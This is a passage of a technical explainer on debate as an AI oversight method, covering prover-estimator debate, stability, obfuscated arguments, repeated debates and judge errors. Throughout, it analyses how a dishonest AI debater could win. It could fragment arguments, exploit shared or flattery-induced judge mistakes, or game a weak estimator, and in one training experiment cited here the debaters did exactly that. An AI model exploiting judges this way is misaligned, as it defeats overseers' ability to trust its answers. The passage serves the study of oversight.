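An estimator that knew every correct answer would achieve the limit with η = 0. The opening draw would match the prover's answer only when that answer was correct, and no bet against a true probability would make a profit. A real estimator does not know every answer, but it only needs estimates that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth. With such estimates, any calculation the prover can make would give nearly the same result, averaged over the questions in μ, whether the subclaims' answers came from the estimator's probabilities or from the truth. The prover's winnings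 are the result of one such calculation, so they cannot be much higher than they would be against the truth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that such an estimator exists by constructing it with online gradient descent, a method that corrects a set of numbers in small steps. The construction starts by giving equal probability to each of the 2^q possible patterns of true and false answers to the q subclaims. It then searches for a test, built from the prover's own strategy, whose average result differs by at least δ between the estimates and the truth. If it finds one, it shifts the estimates to shrink the difference and searches again.

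A standard theorem about gradient descent limits the number of corrections. Over T corrections, the average difference that the tests detect is at most proportional to √(2^q/T). Each test detects a difference of at least δ, so the process must stop within on the order of 2^q/δ² corrections. For a debate of given length, the total allowance η is a fixed multiple of δ, so the estimator's size includes a factor of 1/η².

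The full size grows as 2^(3q)/η². One factor of 2^q comes from the number of corrections, and another from updating the probability of every pattern at each correction. The third can be understood as the computation needed for the tests, since the estimator must add up the probabilities of all the patterns in which a subclaim is true to find that subclaim's probability. With twelve subclaims and the value of η needed for ρ = 4 and d = 5, the formula gives about 10²², leaving out constants and smaller factors. The proof only needs one estimator that works, and a neural network might need far less computation.

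Nobody could carry out the construction in practice, because each correction compares the estimates with the correct answers. The construction proves that a good reply to the prover exists, but reinforcement learning has to find one by other means. It builds the reply for a particular prover's strategy, so the theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover moves first.

The estimator in the proof can consult the prover's strategy at every step of its calculation. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is but the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes debaters with the same knowledge, such as two copies of one model. He would expect a much stronger prover to find arguments that the estimator could not answer.

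### From payoffs to wrong answers

Theorem 6.2 combines the two halves into a bound on residual dishonesty. Let R = ρ^(d+1), and suppose training has produced a prover A and an estimator B in an α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, where the prover answers a fraction γ of questions wrongly. The proof finds a lower and an upper bound on the prover's average payoff, u_A(A, B), and compares them.

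The minimum comes from an honest alternative, A′. Provability may fail on at most a fraction ε/R of questions, and so may stability. On all other questions A′ earns at least 1/R. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for a loss of one unit of payoff on each question where a premise fails, which lowers the average by at most 2ε/R. So against any estimator, A′ earns an average of at least

$$\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{R}.$$

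The trained prover is within α of the best strategy it could have committed to. It may therefore earn less than A′, but by no more than α:

$$u_A(A,B)\;\ge\;\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{R}-\alpha.$$

The maximum comes from soundness. Since A answers a fraction 1 − γ of questions correctly, some estimator B′ would hold it to (1 − γ)/R + η. The trained estimator may not be as good as B′, but it is within α of the best reply. It therefore lets the prover earn at most α more:

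$$u_A(A,B)\;\le\;\frac{1-\gamma}{R}+\eta+\alpha.$$

The minimum cannot exceed the maximum, so

$$\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{R}-\alpha\;\le\;\frac{1-\gamma}{R}+\eta+\alpha.$$

Multiplying by R and rearranging gives the bound:

$$\gamma\;\le\;2\varepsilon+\eta\,\rho^{\,d+1}+2\alpha\,\rho^{\,d+1}.$$

The theorem sets η to ε/R and requires α to be less than ε/R. The middle term is then ε and the last term is less than 2ε, so γ is less than 5ε. Of this 5ε, 2ε accounts for questions on which provability or stability fails, ε for the estimator's imperfect imitation of the truth, and 2ε for imperfect training.

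The training gap enters twice because both players can fall short. The prover may be giving up α by answering wrongly when it could have been honest, and the estimator may be giving up another α by failing to exploit wrong answers. Merlin and Megan's training gaps add up for the same reason. If the prover's gap is α₁ and the estimator's is α₂, the last term becomes (α₁ + α₂)ρ^(d+1).

Without the terms for failed premises and imperfect estimates, the bound would be 2α/Δ, where the payoff gap Δ is 1/ρ^(d+1) and holds only on average over μ.

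### What a 5% target requires

To keep wrong answers below 5%, the trainers have to choose ε = 1%. The requirements then depend on ρ and d. The table compares two debates. The first has five rounds and arguments like the one from the eight favourable studies. The second has three rounds and sturdier arguments, like the one from the twelve studies.

| | ρ = 4, d = 5 | ρ = 2, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ^(d+1) | 4,096 | 16 |
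| Guaranteed payoff for an honest prover | 0.00024 | 0.0625 |
| Training gap α must be below | 2.4 in a million | 625 in a million |
| Provability may fail on at most | 2.4 questions in a million | 625 questions in a million |
| Stability may fail on at most | 2.4 questions in a million | 625 questions in a million |
| Leaf questions if q = 12 | 248,832 | 1,728 |

In both columns, the prover's training gap must be less than 1% of the payoff guaranteed to an honest prover. This requirement is unusually demanding in the longer debate because a single bet on a leaf question can win or lose thousands of times that guaranteed amount, which makes the average payoff very hard to measure precisely.

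The limits on provability and stability are just as strict. In the longer debate, an honest prover may be guaranteed a gain of only 1/4,096 of a unit per question, while the proof allows for a loss of a whole unit on a question where a premise fails. One such loss cancels the guaranteed gains from 4,096 other questions. If provability and stability each failed on one question in 10,000, those failures alone would add 2 × 0.0001 × 4,096 ≈ 0.82, or 82 percentage points, to the bound. In the shorter debate they would add only 0.3 percentage points.

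This makes the provability premise more demanding than it first appears. For the longer debate, some strategy available to the system must correctly answer all but 2.4 questions in a million, along with all the subquestions in their decompositions. The theorem then guarantees that the trained system is right more than 95% of the time. It describes how to get correct answers from a system that can give them almost every time, but does not guarantee anything about questions the system cannot answer.

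A larger training gap has a similar effect. With α = 0.001 and the other terms unchanged, the bound for the shorter debate is 3% + 3.2% = 6.2%. For the longer one, the training term alone is 819%, so the theorem gives no guarantee there.

Still, stability gives a much stronger guarantee than searching the argument at random. Five rounds with twelve subclaims each lead to 248,832 leaf questions. If a false claim depended on a single wrong leaf, a debater choosing at random would reach that leaf once in 248,832 debates on average. Stability rules out honest arguments this fragile, and the payoff gap depends on ρ rather than on the number of subclaims. Adding more studies of the same kind does not shrink the gap, but it does enlarge the estimator in the proof.

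### The error in the first version

The first version of the theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues posted in June 2025, defined stability using conditional probabilities where the proof needed marginal ones. Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen found the error, and a corrected version followed in July 2026.

The marginal probability of a subclaim is its overall probability of being true. Its conditional probability is its probability of being true given the answers already drawn for earlier subclaims. In the drug example, the estimator that declares two of the eight studies unsound gives each study a 75% marginal probability of being sound, but its conditional probabilities can range from 0% to 100%. Once two studies have been drawn as unsound, the rest are certain to be sound, and if the first six are drawn as sound, the last two are certain to be unsound.

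The original definition required the conclusion to withstand estimates only if their conditional errors were small after every possible sequence of earlier answers. But each debate draws only one sequence. The honest prover could look for the largest error along that sequence, but this did not ensure that errors were small along the others. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, which do not depend on the sequence drawn. The prover can therefore identify the subclaim with the largest error, and stability directly limits the error in the main claim.

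The correction changed which arguments the theorem covers. The original version required errors to shrink, by half in its main theorem, from subclaims to the claim they support. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes called this a strong condition because it excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be correct.

With marginal probabilities, errors are never guaranteed to shrink, because an estimator can always claim a 10% chance that all the favourable studies are wrong together. That claim lowers the probability of each study and of the conclusion by the same 10 points. The corrected theorem therefore allows errors to grow, and the payoff gap shrinks accordingly. The final bound also rises from 4ε to 5ε. The theorem now covers a proof in which all twelve steps must hold, but the proof's ρ is 12. Over five rounds, ρ^(d+1)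 is about 3 million, so a 5% target requires a training gap of less than 3.3 in a billion.

### Arguments that are not stable

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Without it, a wrong answer still earns no more than the soundness guarantee allows, but a correct answer is no longer guaranteed to earn more.

Suppose a program works only if all ten of its parts work, each part works only if its own ten parts do, and so on for five levels, giving 100,000 leaf questions. The program has no faults, and the prover correctly says so in a debate designed for ρ = 4. The estimator claims that there is exactly one fault, equally likely to be in any leaf. It gives the whole program a 0% probability of working, each part 90%, each part of a part 99%, and each leaf 99.999%. These estimates are consistent at every level, so the prover gains nothing on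 average from its bets until the leaf question. There the judge confirms that the leaf is correct, and the prover gains 0.00001.

The honest prover would have earned at least 0.00024 with a stable argument, about 24 times what it earned here. If every question were like this one, and α and η had the values required for the 5% target, the inequalities in the proof would allow wrong answers to 99% of questions. The estimator would make the same estimates if the program did contain one fault that neither debater could find. This is the obfuscated argument problem again, but now it reduces the honest prover's reward.

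The trainers can at least notice when this happens. The upper limit on u_A(A, B) does not depend on stability or provability, and it can be rearranged to give

$$\gamma\;\le\;1-\rho^{\,d+1}\,\big(u_A(A,B)-\eta-\alpha\big).$$

In the debate with ρ = 2 and d = 3, suppose η and the estimator's training gap are both 0.000625. If the prover's average payoff is 0.061, at most 4.4% of its answers are wrong. If the payoff is 0.03, the bound is 54%. The prover may then be answering dishonestly, or giving correct answers with arguments too fragile to earn much. The trainers cannot tell which from the payoff, but a payoff this low is a reason not to rely on the system. The formula applies only if the estimator is close to its best reply. A weak estimator could let a dishonest prover earn a high payoff.

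Barnes praised the theorem but doubted that it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She thought the difficulty had always been distinguishing honest arguments from obfuscated ones that look similar. A judge could already avoid being misled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but this would also reject many correct ones. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post with Christiano.

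She saw two ways debate might still succeed. Obfuscated arguments might rarely come up in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because compact, stable arguments support most of a model's knowledge. She thought the people in the earlier physics debates might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Otherwise, a new protocol would have to identify cases where the debaters know which part of an argument would contain a flaw if there were one. For example, a mathematician may be able to tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, even in a long proof where every step matters. The prover-estimator theorem does not account for this ability, because ρ depends only on how the subclaims combine.

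Brown-Cohen and Irving also consider independent evidence as a source of stable arguments. If several pieces of evidence support each small judgment, a majority vote can be right despite a few mistakes. But the judge has to know that the evidence is independent. If twelve favourable drug studies all rely on the same faulty data, for example, the majority can be wrong even though the argument has a low ρ. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often people can find independent evidence and recognise it as such.

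### Training the two debaters

The theorem assumes an approximate equilibrium and does not show that training will reach one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator with reinforcement learning. Both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. They debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, with larger language models replacing the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator at every iteration and the prover at every fifth, in line with the advice to let B adapt to A's current strategy.

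The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, and they did not become more truthful. Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training may not reach the equilibrium at which the incentives favour honesty. They argue that the experiment's small scale does not fully explain the failure.

The experiment is weak evidence about larger systems. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts as closely as possible, whereas in the protocol it loses exactly what the prover gains. The bound on wrong answers applies only when both players are near their best strategies for that zero-sum payoff. An estimator trained to match the judge's verdicts may be far from its best reply to a particular prover.

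## How large is the payoff gap in other debate protocols?

In the simplest recursive debate, debater A splits its claim into q subclaims and states an answer to each. Debater B picks one at random, and they repeat this until a leaf question remains. If A is defending a false claim, at least one of its q answers must be wrong. B therefore lands on another false claim with probability at least 1/q per round, and on a false leaf with probability at least 1/qᵈ after d rounds. An honest A always wins. If a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, the payoff gap is

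$$\Delta=q^{-d}.$$

With ten subclaims and five rounds, Δ is 1 in 100,000. Guaranteeing at most 1% wrong answers would require a training gap below 1 in 10 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that training would take about qᵈ debates before B caught a flaw, and until then a liar and an honest debater would have identical records. Other protocols have larger gaps, but they require more from the debaters or the judge, or work for fewer kinds of argument.

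### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate removes the recursion. A writes out every step of its argument, B names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If people always give the same answer to the same question, a correct argument has no wrong step for B to name, and B can find the error in an incorrect argument by redoing the steps one at a time. The honest side then always wins, so c = 1, s = 0 and Δ = 1, and the bound is γ ≤ α.

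This prevents obfuscated arguments because A cannot leave any large claim unexplained. In the example with two large primes, A would have to write out a separate check for every possible factor, which would take any computer far too long. But A can then use only arguments short enough to write out in full. For the pull request, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the coding system would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An argument with ten subclaims per step and five levels has 100,000 leaf questions. A and B must predict how a person would answer all of them, although a person answers only one.

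A can avoid writing everything down if the computation needs little memory. A states the computation's state at the halfway point, B picks the half that contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. This resembles the debate about counting primes, but here B can find the false half by rerunning the steps. A still has to carry out the whole computation to play honestly.

### When people's answers vary

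Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover human judgments that vary. In their example, A reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and one step depends on whether a person would say that a particular study has a clear methodological flaw. A states that a person would say yes with probability 3/4. If B disagrees, it stops the debate, and the judge collects many people's answers. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4. If B accepts the estimate, a random draw that gives yes with probability 3/4 settles the step, and A continues. Both debaters contribute to the random number, so neither can control the draw. If B never objects, the outcome of the last step decides the debate.

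Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes there is a constant K such that changing each probability by at most e changes the chance of a final yes by less than Ke. The protocol is designed to keep each error below 1/(150K), so that the chance of a final yes changes by less than 1/150.

By definition, the full procedure with real human answers returns the correct answer more than 2/3 of the time and the wrong one less than 1/3. Sampling errors in the debate reduce this difference. Taking them into account, the proof shows that the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least

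$$\left(\frac23-\frac1{150}\right)\left(\frac{49}{50}\right)^2\approx0.634,$$

which the theorem rounds down to 3/5, and accepts a false claim with probability at most

$$\frac13+\frac1{150}+\frac1{25}+\frac1{50}=\frac25.$$

If its opponent plays honestly, a system that can choose which side to argue therefore wins at least 3/5 of the time when it is right and at most 2/5 when it is wrong. The payoff gap is 1/5, so γ ≤ 5α. Using 2/3 and 1/3 would give γ ≤ 3α, but those figures describe the procedure under debate, not the debate itself.

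A computer-checked version of the proof gives both completeness and soundness as 3/5. Irving (2023) explained in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* that both are probabilities of success, so soundness of 3/5 means that an honest opponent defeats a false claim at least 3/5 of the time. The computer-checked protocol differs from the original in a few details and constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise anyone who is unsure to trust the computer-checked constants.

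B is a trained system too, and its training gap adds to A's, as Megan's gap added to Merlin's. If both gaps are α, the bound becomes 10α.

The judge's work does not grow with the length of the argument, but it is enormous. To settle one disputed step, the judge needs

$$192\,(150K)^2\ln 100$$

human answers, which is about 20 million when K = 1 and 2 billion when K = 10. Some of this comes from a loose estimate in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, would give the same accuracy with one sixth as many answers, or about 3.3 million for K = 1. For a fragile argument, K can be as large as the number of steps, and the judge would then need more answers than it would take to check every step once.

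### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Li and colleagues build a simpler protocol around fractional block sensitivity, which equals an argument's stability, ρ. A computer can calculate it from A's answers and the rule for combining them.

A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed together, would reverse the conclusion. In the earlier drug example, more than half of twelve studies had to be sound and favourable, and eight were. Any two of those eight form a sensitive block, but no single study does. To calculate fractional block sensitivity, give each sensitive block B a weight w_B, and make the total weight as large as possible without putting more than 1 on any subclaim:

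$$\text{fbs}=\max\sum_B w_B,\qquad w_B\ge0,\qquad \sum_{B\ni i}w_B\le1\ \text{ for every subclaim } i.$$

The eight studies form 28 pairs, and each study belongs to seven of them. If every pair has a weight of 1/7, the weights of the pairs containing any given study sum to 1, and all 28 weights sum to 4.

A second calculation, called the dual, puts weights tᵢ on the subclaims instead. It makes the total as small as possible while giving every sensitive block a weight of at least 1:

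$$\text{fbs}=\min\sum_i t_i,\qquad t_i\ge0,\qquad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge1\ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

Giving each of the eight studies a weight of 1/2 satisfies this condition, and the total is again 4. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first calculation as packing blocks together and the second as hitting every block. The two calculations always give the same answer because of a general theorem about linear programs, which are problems of maximising or minimising a sum under constraints like these.

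If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and must have a weight of 1, so fractional block sensitivity is 10. Fractional block sensitivity depends on the answers as well as the rule. Suppose a program counts as faulty if any of its ten parts is faulty. If the claim is that only part 3 is faulty, fractional block sensitivity is 1, because only the answer about part 3 can overturn the conclusion. It rises to 10 if the claim is that no part is faulty.

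### A debate that rejects fragile arguments

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice commits to an answer and Bob challenges it. They agree on a limit ρ, and each round has three steps:

1. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims and answers each one. She loses at once if her answers do not imply the claim.
2. Bob solves the dual calculation for her answers. If the total weight is more than ρ, Alice loses at once.
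3. Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the total weight. Alice must defend her answer to it in the next round.

After d rounds, the human judge answers the remaining leaf question. Alice wins if her answer matches.

An honest Alice always wins if she can answer the subclaims and her decomposition stays within the limit. With d = 5 and q = 10, she has to answer 50 subclaims during a debate instead of writing out all 100,000 leaf questions.

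Suppose instead that Alice is defending a wrong answer, and that her argument passes both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims that she answers wrongly. Correcting all of those answers would produce the correct conclusion, which is the opposite of hers, so B is a sensitive block and its subclaims have a combined weight of at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a subclaim from B with probability

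$$\frac{\sum_{i\in B}t_i}{\sum_i t_i}\ge\frac1\rho.$$

Alice then has to defend another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. After d rounds,

$$\Pr[\text{Alice loses}]\ge\rho^{-d}.$$

If Alice fails a check along the way, she loses sooner. The payoff gap is therefore at least ρ⁻ᵈ, or 1/1,024 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. This is almost a hundred times the gap from picking subclaims at random.

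Because the gap holds on each question separately, occasional failures are much less damaging than in prover-estimator debate, whose soundness holds only on average. If Alice cannot defend the correct answer on 1 question in 1,000, comparing her strategy with one that is honest on all the others shows that those failures add at most 0.1 percentage points to the bound on wrong answers. The same failure rate would make the prover-estimator bound useless for ρ = 4 and d = 5.

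### Honesty as a dominant strategy

A strategy is dominant if no other strategy does better, whatever the opponent does. Honesty is dominant for Alice because it wins every time, even against a Bob who ignores the rules for choosing subclaims. It is not quite dominant for Bob in a single debate, because a Bob who knows which subclaim is false can do better by choosing it than by sampling. Li and colleagues call honesty dominant for him too, and the difference almost disappears when they repeat the debate many times, because sampling then catches nearly every wrong answer.

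In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy can change whenever the prover's does, but Bob's sampling works whatever strategy Alice uses. He needs her answers and the agreed rule, but no knowledge of the subject, so an ordinary computer program could play his part. With ten subclaims, it would have at most 1,023 blocks to consider. Training would then involve only one AI system, and the expected reward for a given strategy would stay the same throughout. Using a program would also remove a weakness of the dominance guarantee, which ensures that lying never earns Alice more than honesty, but not that it earns her less. For example, a badly trained Bob who always picked true subclaims would let a dishonest Alice win every debate.

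Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable when honesty is dominant, but they give no experimental results. The small payoff gap also remains an obstacle, because a dishonest Alice may still win 1,023 of every 1,024 debates.

### Repeating the debate

Repetition can make the gap larger. Suppose that Alice and Bob debate the same question m times, and Alice has to win every time. An honest Alice still always wins, but if her answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least

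$$\Delta_m=1-(1-\rho^{-d})^m.$$

For ρ = 4 and d = 5, 100 debates give a gap of 9%, 710 give about 50%, and 4,714 give 99%. Picking subclaims at random with q = 10 would take about 460,000 debates to reach 99%. If the arguments are sturdier and shorter, with ρ = 2 and d = 3, 35 debates are enough to reach 99%.

Repeating the debate on each question increases the payoff a system loses by answering wrongly. A system that answers 1% of questions wrongly may lose only 0.00001 of its average payoff with one debate per question, and loses at least 0.0099 with 4,714 debates. Trainers can therefore guarantee that at most 1% of answers are wrong even when the training gap is about a thousand times larger, but each training question requires 4,714 human answers instead of one.

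A majority vote would not work here, because a dishonest Alice wins most debates. Requiring her to win every debate works only if the judge never errs, since one mistaken verdict would make an honest Alice lose. In doubly-efficient debate with variable judgments, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, so a majority vote works. The honest side wins a majority of 101 debates about 98% of the time, which increases the gap from 0.2 to 0.96. With K = 1, if B objects in every debate, running all 101 could take 2 billion human answers.

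### A limit on better protocols

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better under their assumptions. Their proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker, who sees the full tree of subclaims and may talk to Alice, but can learn the answers to leaf questions only by asking a person. If every decomposition has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who must be right with probability 1 − ε, whatever the human answers are, needs at least

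$$m\ge(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$$

questions. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 1%, this is 1,004. The repeated debate uses about 4.7 times as many.

The proof works by finding a set of leaves where an error would be hard to detect. Fractional block sensitivity multiplies across the d levels, so it is at least ρᵈ for the whole tree. We can therefore assign weights totalling at least ρᵈ to sets of leaves, where changing any one set would overturn the conclusion and the sets containing any given leaf have a total weight of at most 1. If we pick a set with probability proportional to its weight, it contains any given leaf with probability at most 1/ρᵈ. A checker who asks m questions therefore hits the chosen set with probability at most m/ρᵈ, and the same bound holds for at least one particular set.

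Reversing the human answers in that set changes the correct conclusion, but it affects the checker's output only if the checker queries one of those leaves. The checker's probability of outputting yes therefore changes by at most m/ρᵈ. A checker with an error rate of ε must output yes with probability at least 1 − ε in one case and at most ε in the other, so this probability must change by at least 1 − 2ε, which gives the bound.

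Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this result, even though its judge may need to ask only one question. The lower bound counts every human judgment that Bob or the judge consults, and in doubly-efficient debate B predicts the answers to all 100,000 leaf questions. The known lower bound on the judge's questions alone is much smaller. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it grows only with log n for questions whose answers depend on all n input bits.

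The bound also assumes that all the leaf questions are different and that human judgment is a black box, so a checker can get answers only by asking for them. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. They think it implausible that anyone could read human judgment in full, like computer code.

The difficulty remains when there is no opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single prover, which commits to a list of all the human judgments in its computation and then proves that the computation gives the claimed answer on that list. The verifier checks randomly chosen entries with people. This works if the conclusion can tolerate some wrong entries. If it can tolerate 5%, 90 checks find an error with 99% probability whenever there are enough errors to change the conclusion. But a computation with a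 fractional block sensitivity of 1,024 can tolerate errors in at most about 1 in 1,024 entries, so random checks would again need at least about 4,700 human answers.

### Comparing the protocols

The table uses q = 10, ρ = 4 and d = 5. A majority vote in which seven of ten studies support a claim is within the limit of ρ = 4 because its fractional block sensitivity is 3.5. The training gaps are for Alice or debater A and assume the opponent plays as the protocol prescribes. In prover-estimator debate, both players' training gaps must stay below the stated value.

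| Protocol | Payoff gap Δ | α for at most 1% wrong | Gap holds | Human answers per question | Work for the AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of subclaim | 1/100,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | On each question | 1 | Answer 50 subclaims |
| Prover-estimator | 1/4,096 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | On average | 1 | Estimator of size about 5 × 10²¹ in the proof |
| Li and colleagues, one debate | 1/1,024 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | On each question | 1 | Answer 50 subclaims |
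| Li and colleagues, 4,714 debates | 0.99 | 0.0099 | On each question | 4,714 | Answer about 236,000 subclaims |
| Doubly-efficient, fixed judgments | 1 | 0.01 | On each question | 1 | Write out 100,000 leaf steps |
| Doubly-efficient, variable judgments, K = 1 | 0.2 | 0.002 | On each question | About 20 million | Write out 100,000 leaf steps and estimate a probability for each |

The payoff scales differ. In five of the rows, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, while a prover in prover-estimator debate can gain or lose about one unit. Halving that prover's payoffs to match the other rows would reduce the gap to 1/8,192 and the permitted α to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, but would not change the bound on wrong answers.

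On that common scale, a single debate under Li and colleagues' rules allows a training gap about 40 times larger than prover-estimator debate does. A factor of eight comes from the larger payoff gap, and a factor of five comes from the prover-estimator proof's allowances for failed premises, an imperfect estimator and both players' training gaps. Both protocols need stable arguments and a debater who can answer the subclaims, so prover-estimator debate has no advantage in any column of the table. Doubly-efficient debate with fixed judgments has the largest gap and does not need stable arguments, but it only works when the debaters can write out the whole argument.

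## What happens when the judge is wrong?

Most of the bounds so far assume that the judge answers leaf questions correctly, or that mistakes vary from one judgment to the next. Mistakes that everyone shares are more harmful. In the calculations below, the correct answer L(x) is the one that error-free leaf judgments would produce, so a shared mistake counts as an error instead of becoming part of the correct answer.

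### Repeating the judgment

Repeated judgments can average out random error, as the majority vote does in doubly-efficient debate. If the judge is right 60% of the time, taking the majority of 101 judgments raises the payoff gap from 0.2 to 0.96. With a training gap of 0.02, the bound on wrong answers then falls from 10% to about 2%.

If a question misleads most people, so that each judge errs 60% of the time, a majority of 101 judges is wrong about 98% of the time, and the wrong answer's advantage grows from 0.2 to 0.96. Adding judges makes the verdict more likely to be the answer most judges favour, so it reduces errors only if most judges are right.

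In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps if ambiguous wording or one person's lapse caused the mistake, but not if all the raters look up the library version on the same outdated page. AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, cites a finding that the votes of nine frontier models provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

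Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias* that human biases can also produce systematic errors. In a comment on Irving's 2025 post about human error, Roger Dearnaley wrote that some causes of mistakes lead to mostly random errors, but that manipulation, for example by flattery, can lead to errors in a predictable direction. A debater can learn to exploit predictable errors.

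### When a lie pays more than the truth

Suppose the judges share a mistake on a fraction β of questions, and that a wrong answer to one of these earns up to G more than a correct one. On all other questions, a wrong answer still costs at least Δ. At worst, the system answers all of the misjudged questions wrongly. Measured against the best available strategy, the limit is therefore the same as when a wrong answer to these questions costs nothing:

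$$\gamma\le\beta+\frac{\alpha}{\Delta}.$$

The result changes if α measures the shortfall against an honest strategy. On the misjudged questions, the system can earn up to G more than an honest one, which can hide up to βG of losses elsewhere. Its other wrong answers, a fraction γ − β of all questions, lose at least (γ − β)Δ. Then (γ − β)Δ − βG ≤ α, and

$$\gamma\le\beta+\frac{\alpha+\beta G}{\Delta}.$$

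For example, suppose the judge errs at random 10% of the time on 98% of questions, and a shared mistake makes it err 90% of the time on the other 2%. A correct answer earns 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1 on the first group, and the reverse on the second, so G and Δ are both 0.8. With α = 1%, the bound is 3.25% against the best strategy and 5.25% against the honest one.

The two figures differ because the highest-scoring strategy gives wrong answers to the 2% of questions that the judge gets wrong, and so scores 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 more on average than an honest strategy. A system that scores 0.01 less than an honest strategy may therefore score 0.026 less than the highest-scoring strategy, and putting 0.026 into the first formula also gives 5.25%. The first formula applies to an approximate equilibrium, which is defined by comparing a system with every alternative. The second applies when trainers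 estimate the gap by comparing their system with a debater they know to be honest.

A judge's errors can set a lower limit on dishonesty as well as an upper one. Suppose the judge misjudges 2% of questions, and a wrong answer earns exactly 0.8 more on each of them. A perfectly trained system gets all of them wrong. A system with a training gap of 0.01 can answer correctly on misjudged questions making up at most 0.01/0.8 = 1.25% of the total, so at least 0.75% of its answers are wrong.

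Trainers could counter this by sending a random share λ of debates to a more careful panel. If the panel penalises wrong answers by Δ on the misjudged questions, a wrong answer there gains (1 − λ)G − λΔ on average. The gain becomes a loss once

$$\lambda>\frac{G}{G+\Delta}.$$

When G and Δ are equal, the panel has to judge more than half of the debates on those questions. Since nobody knows which questions they are, it would have to judge more than half of all debates.

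### How errors grow from the leaves

In a recursive debate, a mistake about a leaf question matters only if it changes the answer to the original question. The definition of stability by Brown-Cohen and colleagues limits how often this can happen. If each leaf judgment is wrong with probability at most δ, the claims one level up come out wrong with probability at most ρδ, and those above them with probability at most ρ²δ. After d levels,

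$$\Pr[\text{wrong answer to the original question}]\le\rho^{d}\,\delta.$$

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the factor is 1,024, so δ must be below about 1 in 100,000 to guarantee an error of at most 1% at the top. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, a δ of 1 in 800 is enough.

Errors grow this fast only if they occur together. In the earlier drug example, the judge must misjudge at least two of the eight favourable studies to overturn the conclusion. Suppose the judge has a 1% chance of misjudging each study. If the mistakes always come in pairs, the conclusion is wrong 4% of the time, as the formula allows. If they are independent, it is wrong only 0.27% of the time, and if every claim in the tree has at least this margin, the error falls to about 0.02% at the next level up.

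Random errors therefore fade in a stable argument, while shared errors can quadruple at each level. For example, a judge who does not know about a flaw in a common statistical method may wrongly approve every study that uses it. The requirement of 1 in 100,000 guards against the worst pattern of shared errors and is much stricter than would be necessary if errors were independent.

### Winning every debate

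The formula describes what would happen if people answered every leaf question. In an actual debate they answer only one, and a single mistake can then decide the result. This matters most in the repeated protocol of Li and colleagues, where Alice must win all 4,714 debates for ρ = 4 and d = 5. If each leaf judgment is wrong with probability δ, an honest Alice succeeds with probability

$$(1-\delta)^{4714}.$$

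At an error rate of 0.1%, this is less than 1%. At 1 in 100,000, it is about 95%, and it reaches 99% at about 1 in 470,000. The honest debater thus needs a judge about as accurate as the worst-case formula requires.

Counting Alice's losses, instead of failing her after one, would allow for a less reliable judge. Suppose the judge's error rate is the same for every leaf question. An honest Alice loses a fraction δ of her debates. A dishonest Alice ends up defending a false leaf with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, and then loses with probability 1 − δ instead of δ. In total she loses at least

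$$\delta+(1-2\delta)\,\rho^{-d}$$

of her debates. With δ = 4%, that is 4.09% for the liar and 4.00% for the honest Alice. The payoff gap in a single debate has shrunk by only 8%, but telling the two apart with 99% reliability takes about a million debates. The trainers must also know the judge's error rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. A liar could cancel the difference by choosing arguments with slightly easier leaf questions.

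Asking several people each leaf question takes far fewer human answers. If each person errs independently 4% of the time, a majority of eleven is wrong 1.6 times in a million, and an honest Alice wins all 4,714 debates more than 99% of the time. The trainers need about 52,000 human answers for this. If they consult the other ten people only when the first rules against Alice, they need about 7,000, including answers for the extra debates that make up for liars whom the first person wrongly lets through. But if all eleven people make the same mistake about a leaf question, an honest Alice loses every debate that reaches it.

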